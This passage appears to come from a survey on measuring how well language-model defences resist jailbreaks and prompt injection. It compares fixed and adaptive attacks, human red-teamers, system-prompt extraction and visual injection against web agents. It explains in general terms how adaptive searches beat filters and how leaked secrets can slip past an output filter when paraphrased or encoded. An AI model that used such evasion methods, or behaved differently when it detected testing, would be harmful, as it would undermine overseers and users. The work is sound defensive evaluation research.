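With a system prompt, the rate ranges from 71% to 85%. On 100 goals, chance could explain several points of that spread, but it is unlikely to explain the 30-point fall when the system prompt is removed. That fall also complicates tests of defences such as SelfReminder, which add text to the system prompt. If the undefended model has no system prompt, the comparison mixes the effect of the safety instructions with the effect of having any system prompt. Giving the undefended model a neutral system prompt would separate the two.

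Some errors are very hard to notice. Llama 2, for example, normally produces a whitespace token before the opening phrase that GCG tries to elicit. If the researcher's code leaves out this token, the search has to make the whitespace less likely before it can make progress on the phrase. The output still looks normal because the software usually strips whitespace when it turns tokens back into text. Beyer and colleagues found that leaving out the token cut the attack success rate by 28%, and they advise developers to compare the model's reply with the target phrase token by token.

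The marker that closes the user's turn can matter even more. In the 2024 study, the template attack achieved 50 of 60 goals on Llama 2 with the marker in place. When Xu and colleagues removed it, the attack achieved all 60, and the share of prompts that succeeded rose from 3.3% to 13.9%. Some templates became weaker, though, including a role-play template that fell from 96 successes to 56. Whether removing the marker is legitimate depends on the threat model, because someone who runs the model on their own computer can leave it out, but a user of a hosted chatbot normally can't.

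The gaps between studies are larger. Shen and colleagues found that GCG succeeded only 4% of the time without a defence, compared with 71–85% in the experiments above. They generated the attack prompts with Llama 3.1 8B for every target, so GCG was a transferred attack against almost all of the 49 models. They also counted an attack as successful only if the judge gave it a perfect score. The two figures are therefore not directly comparable, although both are labelled GCG.

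### Choosing attacks that differ

A mean success rate gives extra weight to any type of attack that appears several times. The set used by Shen and colleagues includes five role-play templates from the same website. Paraphrasing kept the average success rate of these templates under 2%, compared with 11% for GoalPriority. Without the five templates, paraphrasing loses its lead. It averages 4.8% on the remaining columns, level with SelfDefense and SelfReminder, while GoalPriority averages 4.5%. Averaging within each family of attacks first, and then across families, would reduce the problem. A union rate avoids it for exact copies, since a copy succeeds on the same goals as the original.

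One way to get variety is to sort attacks by how they work. The 2026 survey has seven categories:

- attacks that use the model's probabilities or gradients
- small edits, such as reordering or respacing the text
- prompts written by another language model
- persuasive or misleading framing devised by people
- conversations over several turns
- known weak spots, such as languages with little safety training
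- variations on existing templates

Xu and colleagues chose one or two attacks from most categories, and that choice had a large effect on the result for the leading defence, Hidden State Guard. It clearly failed only against ActorBreaker, which works over several turns, and MultiJail, which translates the request into other languages. Without those two, its average DSR would have been over 99% on both models.

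The cost of running attacks leads evaluators to test a narrower set of them. On Llama 3, the attacks in the survey used between about 900 and about 444,000 tokens per goal. An evaluator with little money will tend to choose templates and simple rewordings, many of which resemble one another.

Categories are only a rough guide, because attacks that work differently may still succeed on the same goals. Attacks with similar success rates aren't necessarily near-copies either, because they may succeed on different goals. The success rates of PAIR and TAP, which extends PAIR's method, are within two percentage points of each other against every defence Shen and colleagues tested. This is consistent with the two being near-copies but doesn't establish it.

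Results for each goal show whether an attack adds anything to a set. Suppose one attack achieves 50 of 100 goals, a second achieves 45 of the same 50, and a third achieves only 15, of which ten are new. The second attack adds nothing to the union rate, while the third raises it from 50% to 60%. An evaluator can build a set by starting with the strongest attack and repeatedly adding the one that achieves the most new goals, until further attacks add little. This selection should use results from several defences. On Mistral, Circuit Breakers removed 86% of MultiJail's successes but Hidden State Guard removed only 20%, so an evaluator who tested only Circuit Breakers might have dropped the attack.

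## Attacks adapted to the defence

Real attackers can study a defence before attacking it, and they can use attacks that even a careful evaluator didn't include. Success rates from a fixed set of attacks therefore can't establish which of two defences is harder to break.

### Why a fixed set gives only a lower bound

The argument has four steps:

1. Robustness depends on the strongest attack that the threat model allows, because nothing stops an attacker from using it.
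2. A fixed set contains only some of the allowed attacks.
3. Adding the missing attacks could raise the share of goals achieved but could never lower it. The measured rate is therefore a lower bound on what the best attacker could achieve.
4. Two lower bounds don't rank two defences, because one true rate may lie much further above its bound than the other.

In the notation of the union rate, let A be all the attacks that the threat model allows and T the ones in the test. Then

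Σᵢ max over T of v(i, d, a) / n ≤ Σᵢ max over A of v(i, d, a) / n.

If the judge's verdicts are correct, the measured union rate for defence d is at most its true worst-case rate on the same goals. A judge that counts failed attacks as successes can push the measured rate above the true worst case.

Suppose a fixed set of attacks succeeds on 5% of goals against Defence G and 10% against Defence H. Defence G recognises the wording of well-known attacks, so an attacker who knows this can rephrase them and achieve 90% of the goals. The best attack on Defence H achieves 40%, so a company that chose by the fixed-set rates would buy the weaker defence. The fixed set underestimates the best attack's success rate by 85 points for G and 30 points for H. G would be the stronger defence only if its underestimate were less than five points larger than H's. Testing 10,000 goals instead of 100 would measure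 the fixed-set rates more precisely but would not correct the underestimates.

The gap between measured and worst-case robustness is likely to differ between defences, because developers know the standard attacks when they build them. Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks*, describe these attacks as a workable substitute for the worst case, which nobody can compute directly. A developer may therefore improve a defence's results against the standard attacks without improving its worst case.

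Random testing can also miss failures that an attacker could find by searching for them deliberately. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* gives the example of a system that fails on one in a billion random inputs. A million random tests would have just under a 0.1% chance of finding a failure.

The threat model should normally assume that the attacker knows how the defence works. Security engineers call this Kerckhoffs' principle. A defender may still keep a small secret, such as a key, if it is easy to replace and nobody can extract it by querying the system.

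Attacks that researchers call "adaptive" vary widely in how closely they fit the defence. In a mild form, the attacker runs a standard search afresh on the defended system. In a stronger form, the attacker works out why the search might fail and changes it accordingly. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) defines an adaptive attack as one constructed after the defence is completely specified, using knowledge of the defence and limited only by the threat model. If the developer then changes the defence, the evaluation needs a new attack.

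### Broken image defences, 2018 to 2020

Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences for image classifiers accepted at ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference. Seven made the model's gradients useless to an attacker, usually without making the model much harder to fool. Some added steps with no usable gradient, some added randomness, and some passed the image through so many stages of computation that the gradient vanished or exploded. An attack that follows the gradient then fails to find images that fool the model, even though they still exist close to the original.

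Where a step in a defence had no usable gradient, the attack ran the real defence to get the model's output but calculated the gradient from a smooth approximation of that step. Where the defence was random, the attack averaged the gradient over many random draws. These methods broke six of the seven defences completely and the seventh partly, within the threat model that each defence's developers had chosen.

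In one case, an adapted attack showed that adding thermometer encoding to adversarial training left a model weaker, although it had seemed to help. Thermometer encoding replaces each pixel's brightness with a row of on-off values, and in adversarial training a model learns from attacked images. The encoding's developers combined the two and reported 80% accuracy under their own attack. The adapted attack cut this to 30%, while adversarial training alone kept 47% accuracy in the same study. The original results had contained a warning sign, because attacks transferred from another model lowered accuracy to 67% and so worked better than an attack with full access to the defended model.

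A year later, *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* turned such experience into advice. It calls robustness a negative goal because the defender has to show that no attack works. It therefore advises developers to try as hard as they can to break their own defence. Running existing attacks at their default settings isn't enough, since researchers tuned those settings against earlier defences. The paper adds that an attacker who breaks a defence by changing the image more than its developers allowed has learned something useful, but hasn't refuted their claim.

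In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) report that developers tested almost no defences with adaptive attacks in 2017, a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. They then attacked thirteen recent defences, almost all of which had been tested this way, and broke every one. In most cases, accuracy under attack fell to that of a model with no defence.

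Many developers had reused an attack that broke an earlier defence without adapting it to the new one. Others had optimised an objective that didn't match attack success, so even a perfect search could have failed. Tramèr and colleagues used only known techniques, and their attacks were simpler than those in the original papers. They found that no single strategy would have broken all thirteen defences, and concluded that nobody can automate adaptive attacks. An off-the-shelf suite such as AutoAttack can therefore expose a weak defence, but passing it doesn't show that a defence is strong.

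Athalye and colleagues could not push accuracy below the claimed level for two of the nine defences they tested, both based on adversarial training. For one of these, the developers had claimed only about 16% accuracy under attack, because they had tested it against a strong attack themselves.

### Twelve defences for language models

In October 2025, Nasr and colleagues tested language model defences with attacks adapted to each defence, as earlier studies had done for image classifiers. Their work appeared at the USENIX Security conference in 2026. They argue that evaluation had gone backwards, because developers were again testing defences with fixed lists of old prompts or with standard searches that used little computation.

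"The Attacker Moves Second" tested twelve defences of four kinds: instructions added to the prompt, further training of the model, separate filters, and methods that rely on a secret. The attacks came from four families: gradient search, reinforcement learning, search guided by a language model, and human testers. In all four, the attacker repeatedly proposes inputs, scores the results and uses the best to make new proposals. For each defence, the paper used the attack its authors expected to work best.

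Attack success rates were originally reported as near zero for most of the twelve defences, but the adapted attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them. Against RPO, the optimised addition to the prompt, reinforcement learning achieved 98% of HarmBench goals and gradient search achieved 96%. Another defence, Data Sentinel, instructs a model to repeat a secret key while ignoring the incoming text, and treats the text as hostile if the model fails. The adapted attack passed this check and made the target model do the attacker's task instead of the user's with over 80% accuracy, about the same as without the defence.

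The prompt injection tests used 80 cases from AgentDojo, a benchmark with simulated e-mail and travel tools. The static attack was a single template that comes with the benchmark. In the adaptive attack, a language model searched for successful injections by writing eight at a time, using the results of earlier ones, with up to 800 queries per case. When the defence was a filter, the search also received the filter's confidence score. A second model rated each attempt from 1 to 10, because a yes-or-no result would not have distinguished near misses from other failures.

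| Defence | Gemini 2.5 Pro, static | Gemini 2.5 Pro, adaptive | GPT-5 Mini, static | GPT-5 Mini, adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 0% | 75% |
| Spotlighting | 28% | 99% | 0% | 47% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | 21% | 95% | 0% | 69% |
| Protect AI | 15% | 90% | 0% | 81% |
| PromptGuard | 26% | 94% | 0% | 75% |
| Model Armor | 28% | 90% | 0% | 56% |
| MELON | 0% | 89% | 0% | 71% |
| PIGuard | 0% | 71% | 0% | 49% |

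The GPT-5 Mini columns are the clearest case of an uninformative lower bound. The static attack never succeeded, even with no defence, so all eight systems tie at zero. With no successes in 80 cases, the 95% upper bound on the static attack's success rate is about 3.7%, yet the adaptive search succeeded on 75% of cases against the undefended model. That bound applies only to other cases attacked with the same template, and the search used different attacks.

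PIGuard, a filter for injected instructions, was the most resistant defence on Gemini, with an attack success rate of 71%. But the share of ordinary tasks that Gemini completed fell from 74% to 39% with PIGuard in place, and Nasr and colleagues doubt that it would keep its advantage if it were tuned to raise fewer false alarms.

GPT-5 Mini was the other exception. The researchers believe that a larger budget, such as several searches run in parallel, would raise its attack success rates too, but they didn't test this. They conclude that defences based on prompting add no robustness. The Gemini figures fit this conclusion, but the attack success rate on GPT-5 Mini was 47% with Spotlighting and 75% without it, and the model completed slightly more ordinary tasks with the defence. A gap of 28 points on 80 cases is too large for the choice of cases to explain, so Spotlighting probably made this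 model harder to attack within 800 queries. The 81% rate with the Protect AI filter shouldn't count as evidence that the filter made the model weaker, because the calculation left out attack goals that the filter had made impossible.

An attack can succeed more often when it uses knowledge of the defence. On the model Llama 3.3 70B, the search succeeded against MELON 76% of the time without information about the defence's second run on a different task. With a full description of MELON, the search found injections that took effect only in the ordinary run, and its success rate rose to 95%.

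When choosing the twelve defences, Nasr and colleagues left out systems that plan all their actions before reading any untrusted data, because the attack could not have succeeded against them in most of the chosen cases. Such systems suit only some tasks. The study is strong evidence against defences that depend on a model or filter recognising an attack, but it has little bearing on defences that block attacks through the system's design.

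### People against automated search

Automated attacks can fail where people succeed. Competition participants collectively broke all 29 systems in the comparison, while the automated search broke 69%.

The number of people who tried raises the collective figure. If each of 100 people independently has a 5% chance of breaking a system, the chance that at least one succeeds is 99%. Nasr and colleagues report that the search's results varied widely between runs, so repeating it many times would probably have broken more systems. Of the three people who attempted all 29 scenarios, only one did better than the search. People also spent more time on some scenarios than on others, while the search followed the same routine on each.

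The figures show that every system the search failed to break had weaknesses, so the search's success rate is only a lower bound on what a stronger attack could achieve. They don't show that a typical tester does better than the search.

In an earlier study, *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet*, Li, Han and colleagues (2024) found a larger gap between human and automated attacks. They hired experienced testers to attack four defences through an ordinary chat window, using 240 HarmBench requests. Up to three testers tried each request in turn, with 30 minutes each. Human reviewers and a GPT-4o judge then checked the apparent successes. On the three defences that the researchers could also attack with software, the testers' success rate was 19.6 to 65.4 percentage points higher than that of six automated attacks combined.

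The fourth defence was a commercial system called CYGNET. Attacks on it had a success rate of zero in its developers' automated tests, but human testers reached 70.4%. The testers also broke CYGNET more often than RR, the training method behind Circuit Breakers, although CYGNET had looked stronger.

Li and colleagues advise caution in comparing the human testers with the automated attacks. The testers could hold a conversation, and about 92% of their successes took more than one turn, whereas the software sent a single message. The gap therefore reflects both human ingenuity and a wider threat model. The figure of zero for CYGNET also comes from a different experiment. Still, ordinary chatbots allow conversations, so the single-turn tests left out something any user could do. The models date from 2024, and the rates are weak evidence about current ones.

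### No leaks in 15,000 attempts

In *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models*, Deep, Emmons and colleagues (2026) seem to have found a defence that survives adaptive attack. They put three secrets, including a database access code, in a model's system prompt and tried to extract them under nine configurations, using more than 20,000 attacks. Gemini 2.5 Pro was both the attacker and the target, with its built-in safety filters turned off. In each round the attacker sent ten prompts, then used the five best to help write the next ten.

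Defences that seemed strong in a short test failed in a longer one. The sandwich defence states the security rules at both ends of the prompt. Its worst leak in the first 25 rounds scored 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1, but a leak in round 277 scored 0.95. A filter on incoming messages failed in round 39, plain security instructions in round 49, and an instruction to rank the system prompt above the user in round 247. The failures came suddenly after long stretches with scores near zero.

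The exception was an output filter, a program that blocks any response containing text from the system prompt. Alone or combined with the other defences, it let nothing through in what the paper counts as 15,000 attacks. (It describes six runs of 5,000, which would make 30,000, so the smaller figure may refer to each configuration.)

If the 15,000 attempts were independent, the 3/n rule would put the leak rate below 0.02%. But each round builds on the last, so a run that starts in an unpromising direction can produce thousands of related failures. The sandwich defence withstood 2,760 attempts before it failed. A more cautious analysis treats each run as one observation. With no successes in three runs of the filter alone, the 95% upper limit on the chance that a new run would succeed is 63%. Even with all six runs counted together, the limit is 39%. All the runs also attacked the same model,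 so they don't show how the result varies between targets.

A bigger problem is that the scoring program detects leaks by looking for exact text from the system prompt, and the filter already blocks responses that contain such text. This leaves the scorer almost nothing to count. The developers acknowledge that both programs miss secrets that the model paraphrases or encodes. A response containing such a secret would reach the attacker, but the experiment would record it as a failed attack.

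Nothing steered the search toward such responses either, because they scored zero. An attacker who knew about the filter would have looked for them first. By the standard of Athalye and colleagues, this attack used feedback from its failures but wasn't adapted to the output filter. The experiment shows that the filter reliably stops exact copies, which is useful, but not that secrets are safe behind it. Deep and colleagues recommend this kind of testing, and some of them work for a company that sells it.

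### Web agents and a change of ranking

*Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (Zhang, Zhong and colleagues, November 2026) shows that the ranking of defences can change in practice. It tests attacks on AI agents that carry out tasks on websites. The attacker controls a pop-up that looks like an ordinary notice but leads to a hostile page or a harmful download. An attack succeeds only if the agent completes the harmful action, such as typing into a fake sign-in form, before the defence raises an alarm.

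The researchers tested eleven defence configurations on browser-use agents, which read a page's list of buttons and links as well as a screenshot, and ten on computer-use agents, which see only the screenshot. Both kinds ran on Qwen3-VL-8B, a small open-weight model. The fixed attack used the same pages against every defence. In the adaptive attack, a language model received a description of the defence and revised the page's wording and appearance over up to ten rounds. The researchers then ran each chosen page three more times and calculated the attack success rate from these new runs alone, to exclude lucky results from the search.

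| Defence | Browser-use, fixed | Browser-use, adaptive | Computer-use, fixed | Computer-use, adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SnapGuard | 15.9% | 80.6% | 24.3% | 78.3% |
| In-Context Defense | 90.9% | 95.2% | 36.9% | 69.8% |
| DeAction | 70.4% | 74.1% | 60.9% | 88.3% |
| WARD-2B | 87.0% | 92.0% | 91.5% | 96.1% |

SnapGuard, which looks for signs of injection in the screenshot, did far better than the other defences against the fixed attack. Nearly all its alarms came from a check on the page's visual complexity, which plain borders in the screenshots happened to trigger. SnapGuard lost its advantage once the attacker could change the page's appearance. DeAction, which compares each proposed action with the user's task, then had the lowest attack success rate on browser-use agents. In-Context Defense, which gives the agent worked examples of caution, had the lowest rate on computer-use agents.

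The final ranking on browser-use agents is less certain than the collapse of SnapGuard's lead, because the ranking rests on a gap of 6.5 points from 180 related pages on ten websites. DeAction also raised alarms in 43 of 60 runs on harmless pages there, while SnapGuard raised none.

Adaptive attacks had an average success rate of about 92% against both browser-use and computer-use agents. The fixed attack already averaged about 81% on browser-use agents and 78% on computer-use agents, because most of the defences had little effect on it. Adaptation made the most difference against the few defences that had looked effective.

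Zhang and colleagues also retrained one detector, WARD-2B, on their attack pages. The fixed attack never succeeded against the retrained version, but it now raised false alarms on 39% of harmless pop-ups for computer-use agents and 77% for browser-use agents. This is another result from a fixed attack, and a fair test would need a new search for attacks against the retrained detector.

### Objections to adaptive tests

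Tailored attacks are hard to reproduce because their success depends on the skill of whoever designs them. Anyone can rerun a fixed set of attacks and get much the same answer, but that answer is still only a lower bound on attack success. Researchers can make tailored attacks easier to repeat by publishing their code and describing their initial hypotheses and experiments as well as the final attacks, as Tramèr and colleagues did. Developers can help by releasing working versions of their defences. Athalye and colleagues spent five times as long rebuilding the 2018 defences as they did evaluating them, according to *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*.

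Some tailoring is also small enough to describe in a few lines. *Revisiting JBShield* (2026) cites a study by Schwinn and Geisler in which three changes to the developers' own white-box attack raised its success rate against Circuit Breakers to 100%. Language models can now do part of the tailoring, as the searches by Nasr and colleagues and by Zhang and colleagues show, which weakens the 2020 conclusion that nobody can automate it. Other attackers can also reuse adapted attacks. When Zhang and colleagues sent their adapted pages to agents built on two other models, average success rates stayed between 84% and 95%.

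Unequal effort is a harder problem. If a team spends a month attacking one defence and an afternoon on another, the first may look worse only because the team worked harder on it. Nasr and colleagues warn that their own robustness figures are not necessarily comparable across defences, and that they didn't set out to compare them. They aimed to show that the original evaluations were misleading, which takes only one successful attack on each defence. The survey *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) likewise finds no basis for a universal ranking of defences, because researchers have tested them with different levels of access and budgets.

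An adaptive attack's success rate is still only a lower bound on what the strongest possible attack could achieve, though it is usually closer than a standard attack's rate. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* suggests doubling the number of search steps to confirm that the success rate doesn't rise. It also suggests checking that the adaptive attack succeeds more often than every other attack, since an attacker who knows the defence can always fall back on a standard one.

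*Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) reports preliminary tests of a defence that controls an agent's actions from outside the model. Over three runs, the original attack succeeded 4.2% of the time and the adaptive attack 2.6%. The adaptive attacker could have used the original attack, so the lower rate suggests that the new attack was not the strongest available, or that the difference is noise. The defence may well be good, but this test gives only weak support for it.

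Real attackers run out of money, lose their accounts or move on to an easier target. *Beware the Black-Box* (2020) therefore tested nine image defences against black-box attackers of varying strength, to see whether defences that fail against attackers with full access might still help against weaker ones. Nasr and colleagues also grant that filters have practical value because they stop some unsophisticated attacks. For a company whose main problem is casual misuse, the success rate of common attacks may matter more than the worst case.

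A limit on an attack belongs in the threat model if the service imposes it, for example by closing an account after 20 blocked messages, but not if it exists only because the evaluator ran out of time or money. An attacker may still get around an account limit by opening more accounts. Athalye and colleagues add that a defence that takes ten seconds to break is no more robust than one that takes one second. That is fair for small differences in computing time, but a tenfold difference could matter if every attempt costs money or risks detection.

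When anyone can download a model, its developer can't enforce a limit on attackers. *A Few Steps Further* (Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues, 2026) makes this point about defences meant to stop people from removing a model's safeguards by further training. Researchers usually test these defences with a fixed amount of training, but someone who has the weights can train for longer.

The last objection is that an unlimited attack budget makes every defence look alike. If all of them fail 95% of the time, the results don't help a buyer choose between them. Sometimes that is the right conclusion, and the buyer should choose on cost and effect on harmless use, or put a safeguard somewhere else. But strong attacks have not always erased the differences. In 2018, adversarial training kept 47% accuracy when several rival defences fell to zero. On Gemini, the attack success rate was 71% with PIGuard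 and at least 89% with every other defence. On computer-use agents, it was 69.8% with In-Context Defense and 99% with a simple warning in the prompt. Reporting results at several budgets would preserve more of these differences than a single final figure.

### A common set and a tailored attack

Fixed and adaptive tests have complementary weaknesses, so there is a good case for running both. The common set treats every defence alike, costs little to repeat and identifies defences that fail against attacks already in circulation. The tailored attack gives a better estimate of what a determined attacker could do. The procedure could be as follows:

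1. Run the same set of attacks on every system, including the undefended one.
2. Give the attacker a full description of each defence, and the same budget of queries, computation and working hours for each.
3. Start the tailored attack from the best results of the common set, and count a goal as achieved if either succeeds. The combined rate then can't be lower than the common one.
4. Record the rate at several points in the budget, and extend the search to see whether it is still rising.
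5. If the developer changes the defence in response, repeat the tailored attack.

Equal budgets don't guarantee equally good attacks, because an attacker may happen to know more about one kind of defence. Having a second team attack each system would reveal some of that variation. When a tailored attack would exceed the budget, evaluators can name the defence that didn't receive one. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026) does this, basing its results on attackers who know the defence and identifying the one defence that could not be tested that way within the budget.

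The table gives invented results of this kind for Defences G and H. The tailored columns include goals that the common set achieved.

| Defence | Common set | Tailored, 20 queries per goal | Tailored, 100 queries | Tailored, 800 queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| G | 5% | 12% | 45% | 88% |
| H | 10% | 18% | 30% | 38% |

G does better up to 20 queries, and H does much better from 100 queries onward. A service that can reliably limit each attacker to 20 queries has reason to choose G. A developer who releases the model's weights can't enforce a query limit and should choose H.

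## From a success rate to a claim of robustness

Suppose a company adds a filter to its e-mail assistant and tests it on a public benchmark of 100 prompt injections. The attacker tries each injection once, using a template published with the benchmark. Twenty succeed without the filter and two with it, so the company reports an attack success rate (ASR) of 2%. People might take that figure to support any of four claims.

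### Four claims from one number

| Claim | What it needs besides the 2% |
|---|---|
| Observation: these attacks failed on 98 of these 100 cases | Correct verdicts and an accurate description of the test |
| Comparison: this filter beats a rival under these conditions | The rival's results with the same cases, attack, budget and judge, and enough cases to rule out chance |
| Guarantee: no attacker within the threat model will succeed | A proof, or another good reason to think that no permitted attack works |
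| Forecast: harm in real use will be rare | How often real attackers try, which attacks they use, and what follows a success |

Chouldechova and colleagues similarly distinguish between descriptive statements about the outcomes of a particular test, inferential statements that generalise beyond it, and evaluative judgements that one method is superior. A drug with a better survival rate may still be the worse treatment if it has severe side effects or few patients can afford it. Likewise, a filter with a lower ASR may be the worse product if it blocks too many ordinary e-mails.

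The observation needs the least support because it covers only what happened. To generalise to other injections of the same kind, the company needs a confidence interval, which runs from 0.6% to 7.0% by the Wilson method.

Suppose a rival filter lets through 5 of the same 100 injections. An exact paired test gives a p-value between 0.25 and 0.45, depending on how many injections get past both filters, so the difference could easily be chance.

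The guarantee is already false, since two attacks succeeded. A fixed test gives only a lower bound on the best attacker's success rate, so it can't support even the weaker claim that no permitted attacker will exceed 2%. Nasr and colleagues measured static success rates as low as 1% against two prompt-based defences, and their adaptive search then succeeded more than 95% of the time.

The forecast depends on facts about the world outside the test:

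harmful incidents = messages × share carrying an attack × success rate × share of successes that cause harm.

If the assistant reads ten million messages a day and one in 10,000 carries an injection, it faces 1,000 attacks a day. At a 2% success rate, 20 of them succeed, and if half of those cause harm, the company has ten incidents a day. But real attackers don't pick injections at random from a benchmark. Someone who finds an injection that works can send it to every customer, and the success rate in use will then approach the rate for that injection. Other safeguards can reduce the number of incidents. For example, if the assistant asks the user to confirm every payment, a successful injection may do no harm.

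The forecast also assumes that the model will behave in use as it did in the test. This assumption is weaker for models that can tell when they are being tested. Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, notes that OpenAI's own evaluations showed more signs of this awareness in GPT-6.2 Astra than in GPT-6 Astra.

### Finding a flaw and estimating a rate

Some tests look for a weakness that the developer can fix, and others estimate how often attacks succeed. If the seventh of 100 injections almost works, it makes sense for a tester looking for a weakness to drop the remaining 93 and spend the rest of the budget on that one. Doing so would invalidate an estimate of the success rate, because the results would describe the most promising case instead of the whole set. To estimate a rate, the tester has to choose the cases beforehand and give each the same budget.

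Flaw-finding suits a developer who can still change the system. It also suits anyone who wants to refute a claim that attacks can't succeed, since one verified break is enough to do so. Rate estimation is better for comparing versions, checking that an update hasn't made things worse, and deciding how much to spend on later safeguards.

A search that finds nothing is harder to interpret, because the strength of the evidence depends on how good the search was. Suppose the company thinks there is a 50% chance that its filter has a serious flaw. If the search would find such a flaw 80% of the time, finding nothing lowers that probability to 17%. If the search would find it only 10% of the time, the probability falls to 47%. Testers could estimate the strength of a search by planting a known weakness and counting how many searchers find it.

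An outside test of GPT-6.2 Astra found a flaw in one layer of its protection. SecureBio, an organisation that assesses biological risks, received access to several configurations on 26 October 2026 and delivered preliminary findings four days later. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes an early configuration, with the system-level biological classifiers turned off, that rarely refused requests for help with evading screening. OpenAI then supplied an updated version that refused every request in the test. The configurations with full production safeguards had refused all along, so another layer covered the flaw.

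The perfect score after the fix shows that OpenAI closed the gap SecureBio had found. It is weaker evidence about similar requests, because OpenAI had learned of the problem from that same test. A fresh set of requests would give a better estimate. Regression testing, in which a developer replays old jailbreaks against a new model, has the same limitation because it can only detect the return of known flaws. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra sensibly lists such replays alongside new rounds of automated attacks.

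### Effort to a first break

Two systems can have the same attack success rate even if one took an afternoon to break and the other a month. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests leading models, therefore records how long its experts need to find a universal jailbreak, a method that works across a range of forbidden requests. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) compares two models released six months apart, using requests related to biological misuse. The experts needed about 10 minutes for the earlier model and more than seven hours for the later one. The institute still found universal jailbreaks in every system it tested.

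The time experts take to break a defence is easier to relate to real attackers than a percentage is, but it depends on who the experts are and what they already know. A team that has just broken one version of a filter may break the next one quickly, even if a newcomer would find the two equally hard. Better automated tools also shorten the time, even if the defence hasn't changed.

Some testers will give up before they break a system, and leaving them out makes the system look weaker than it is. Suppose three testers break a system after 2, 5 and 9 hours, while two others stop at 10 hours without breaking it. The successful testers took 5.3 hours on average. The median for all five is 9 hours, because the two who stopped would have needed more than 10. Dividing the 36 hours that all five spent by the three breaks gives 12 hours per break.

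Bug bounties, in which a company pays outsiders to report flaws, draw far more hours of testing. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) describes a bounty on a version of Claude guarded by filters that Anthropic had trained on examples generated from written rules. Over two months, 183 people spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more on it. None found a universal jailbreak that met the programme's standard, which required detailed answers to all ten forbidden questions. That version refused too many harmless requests to be practical, so Anthropic built a more usable one and opened it to the public in February 2025. Of the 339 people who spent an estimated 3,700 hours attacking it, four got through all eight levels of the challenge, one of them with a universal jailbreak.

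If breaks arrived at a constant rate, no breaks in 3,000 hours would put the 95% upper limit at about one break per 1,000 hours. At that limit, 1,000 people trying for an hour each would be expected to find about one break. The constant rate is also doubtful, because a few skilled testers probably account for most of the chance of success, and testers who share their discoveries would make faster progress.

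### Extrapolating over many attempts

An evaluator may be able to afford 100 attempts per goal but want to know what would happen after 10,000. Hughes, Price and colleagues (2024) studied this in *Best-of-N Jailbreaking*, the paper that introduced the attack that makes random changes to a prompt before each attempt. With 10,000 attempts per request, the attack succeeded on 89% of requests to GPT-4o and 78% of requests to Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They found that the success rate after N attempts roughly followed

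−log ASR(N) = a × N^(−b),

where a and b are constants that the evaluator fits to the early results. On a graph with logarithmic scales on both axes, −log ASR against N is a straight line that can be extended to the right.

This pattern is surprising at first, because for a goal with success chance p per attempt, the chance that all N attempts fail shrinks exponentially, as (1 − p)^N. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025) attributes the pattern to the mix of easy and hard goals. Suppose the share of goals with a success chance below p is proportional to p^b when p is small. After N attempts, the goals not yet achieved are mostly those with p below about 1/N, and their share is proportional to N^(−b). When the attack success rate (ASR) is high, −log ASR is nearly equal to this share, so it also falls roughly as N^(−b).

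Gray Swan's results for Claude Opus 4.5 provide a small check on the formula. Fitting it to the success rates after one attempt (4.7%) and ten attempts (33.6%) gives b = 0.45 and predicts a rate of 68% after 100 attempts. The measured rate was 63%.

A single figure such as the filter's 2% doesn't determine the curve. If b is 0.2, the formula gives 21% after 100 attempts, and if b is 0.45 it gives 61%. The company would need results for at least two numbers of attempts, and preferably several, to see whether the points lie on a line.

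The formula also always predicts that the success rate will approach 100% with enough attempts, which is wrong if some goals are impossible, for example because the assistant has no access to the tool the attacker needs. It assumes, too, that later attempts are like earlier ones. The sandwich defence tested by Deep and colleagues leaked almost nothing for 2,760 attempts and then failed, and a line fitted to the early scores would have given little warning. A judge's false positives can also produce a rising curve even when the attack never works.

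Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) ask a different question in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*. A developer may test a few thousand queries before release, while users send billions afterwards. Each query has its own probability p of producing the unwanted behaviour, and the concern is how large p becomes for the worst query as the number of queries grows. They transform p into a score,

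ψ = −log(−log p),

which rises with p. Statistical theory about extreme values suggests that, near the top of the distribution, the logarithm of the share of queries scoring above ψ is close to a straight line:

log(share above ψ) = c − dψ.

The highest score among n queries lies roughly where that share equals 1/n, so

highest ψ ≈ (c + log n) / d.

Each tenfold increase in queries raises the highest score by the same amount. Suppose the worst of 100 queries has p = 10⁻⁹ and the worst of 1,000 has p = 10⁻⁶. The exponent then shrinks by a factor of 1.5 with every tenfold increase. The worst of 10,000 queries should have p = 10⁻⁴, and the worst of a million about 1.7%, so a behaviour that is very unlikely to appear in the test becomes likely after release.

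Jones and colleagues found that such forecasts could predict the emergence of several kinds of unwanted behaviour over as much as a thousandfold increase in queries. The method needs accurate values for very small probabilities, which a developer can sometimes calculate from the probabilities the model assigns to each word. It also assumes that later queries come from the same distribution as the tested ones. Ordinary traffic may satisfy that assumption for a while, but it fails when an attacker searches for the worst query or when many users copy a jailbreak from a forum.

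### Certified bounds

A certificate is a proof that no input within a defined set can change the system's output. It can support a guarantee of robustness within that set, which a success rate cannot, because it covers even attacks that nobody has invented yet.

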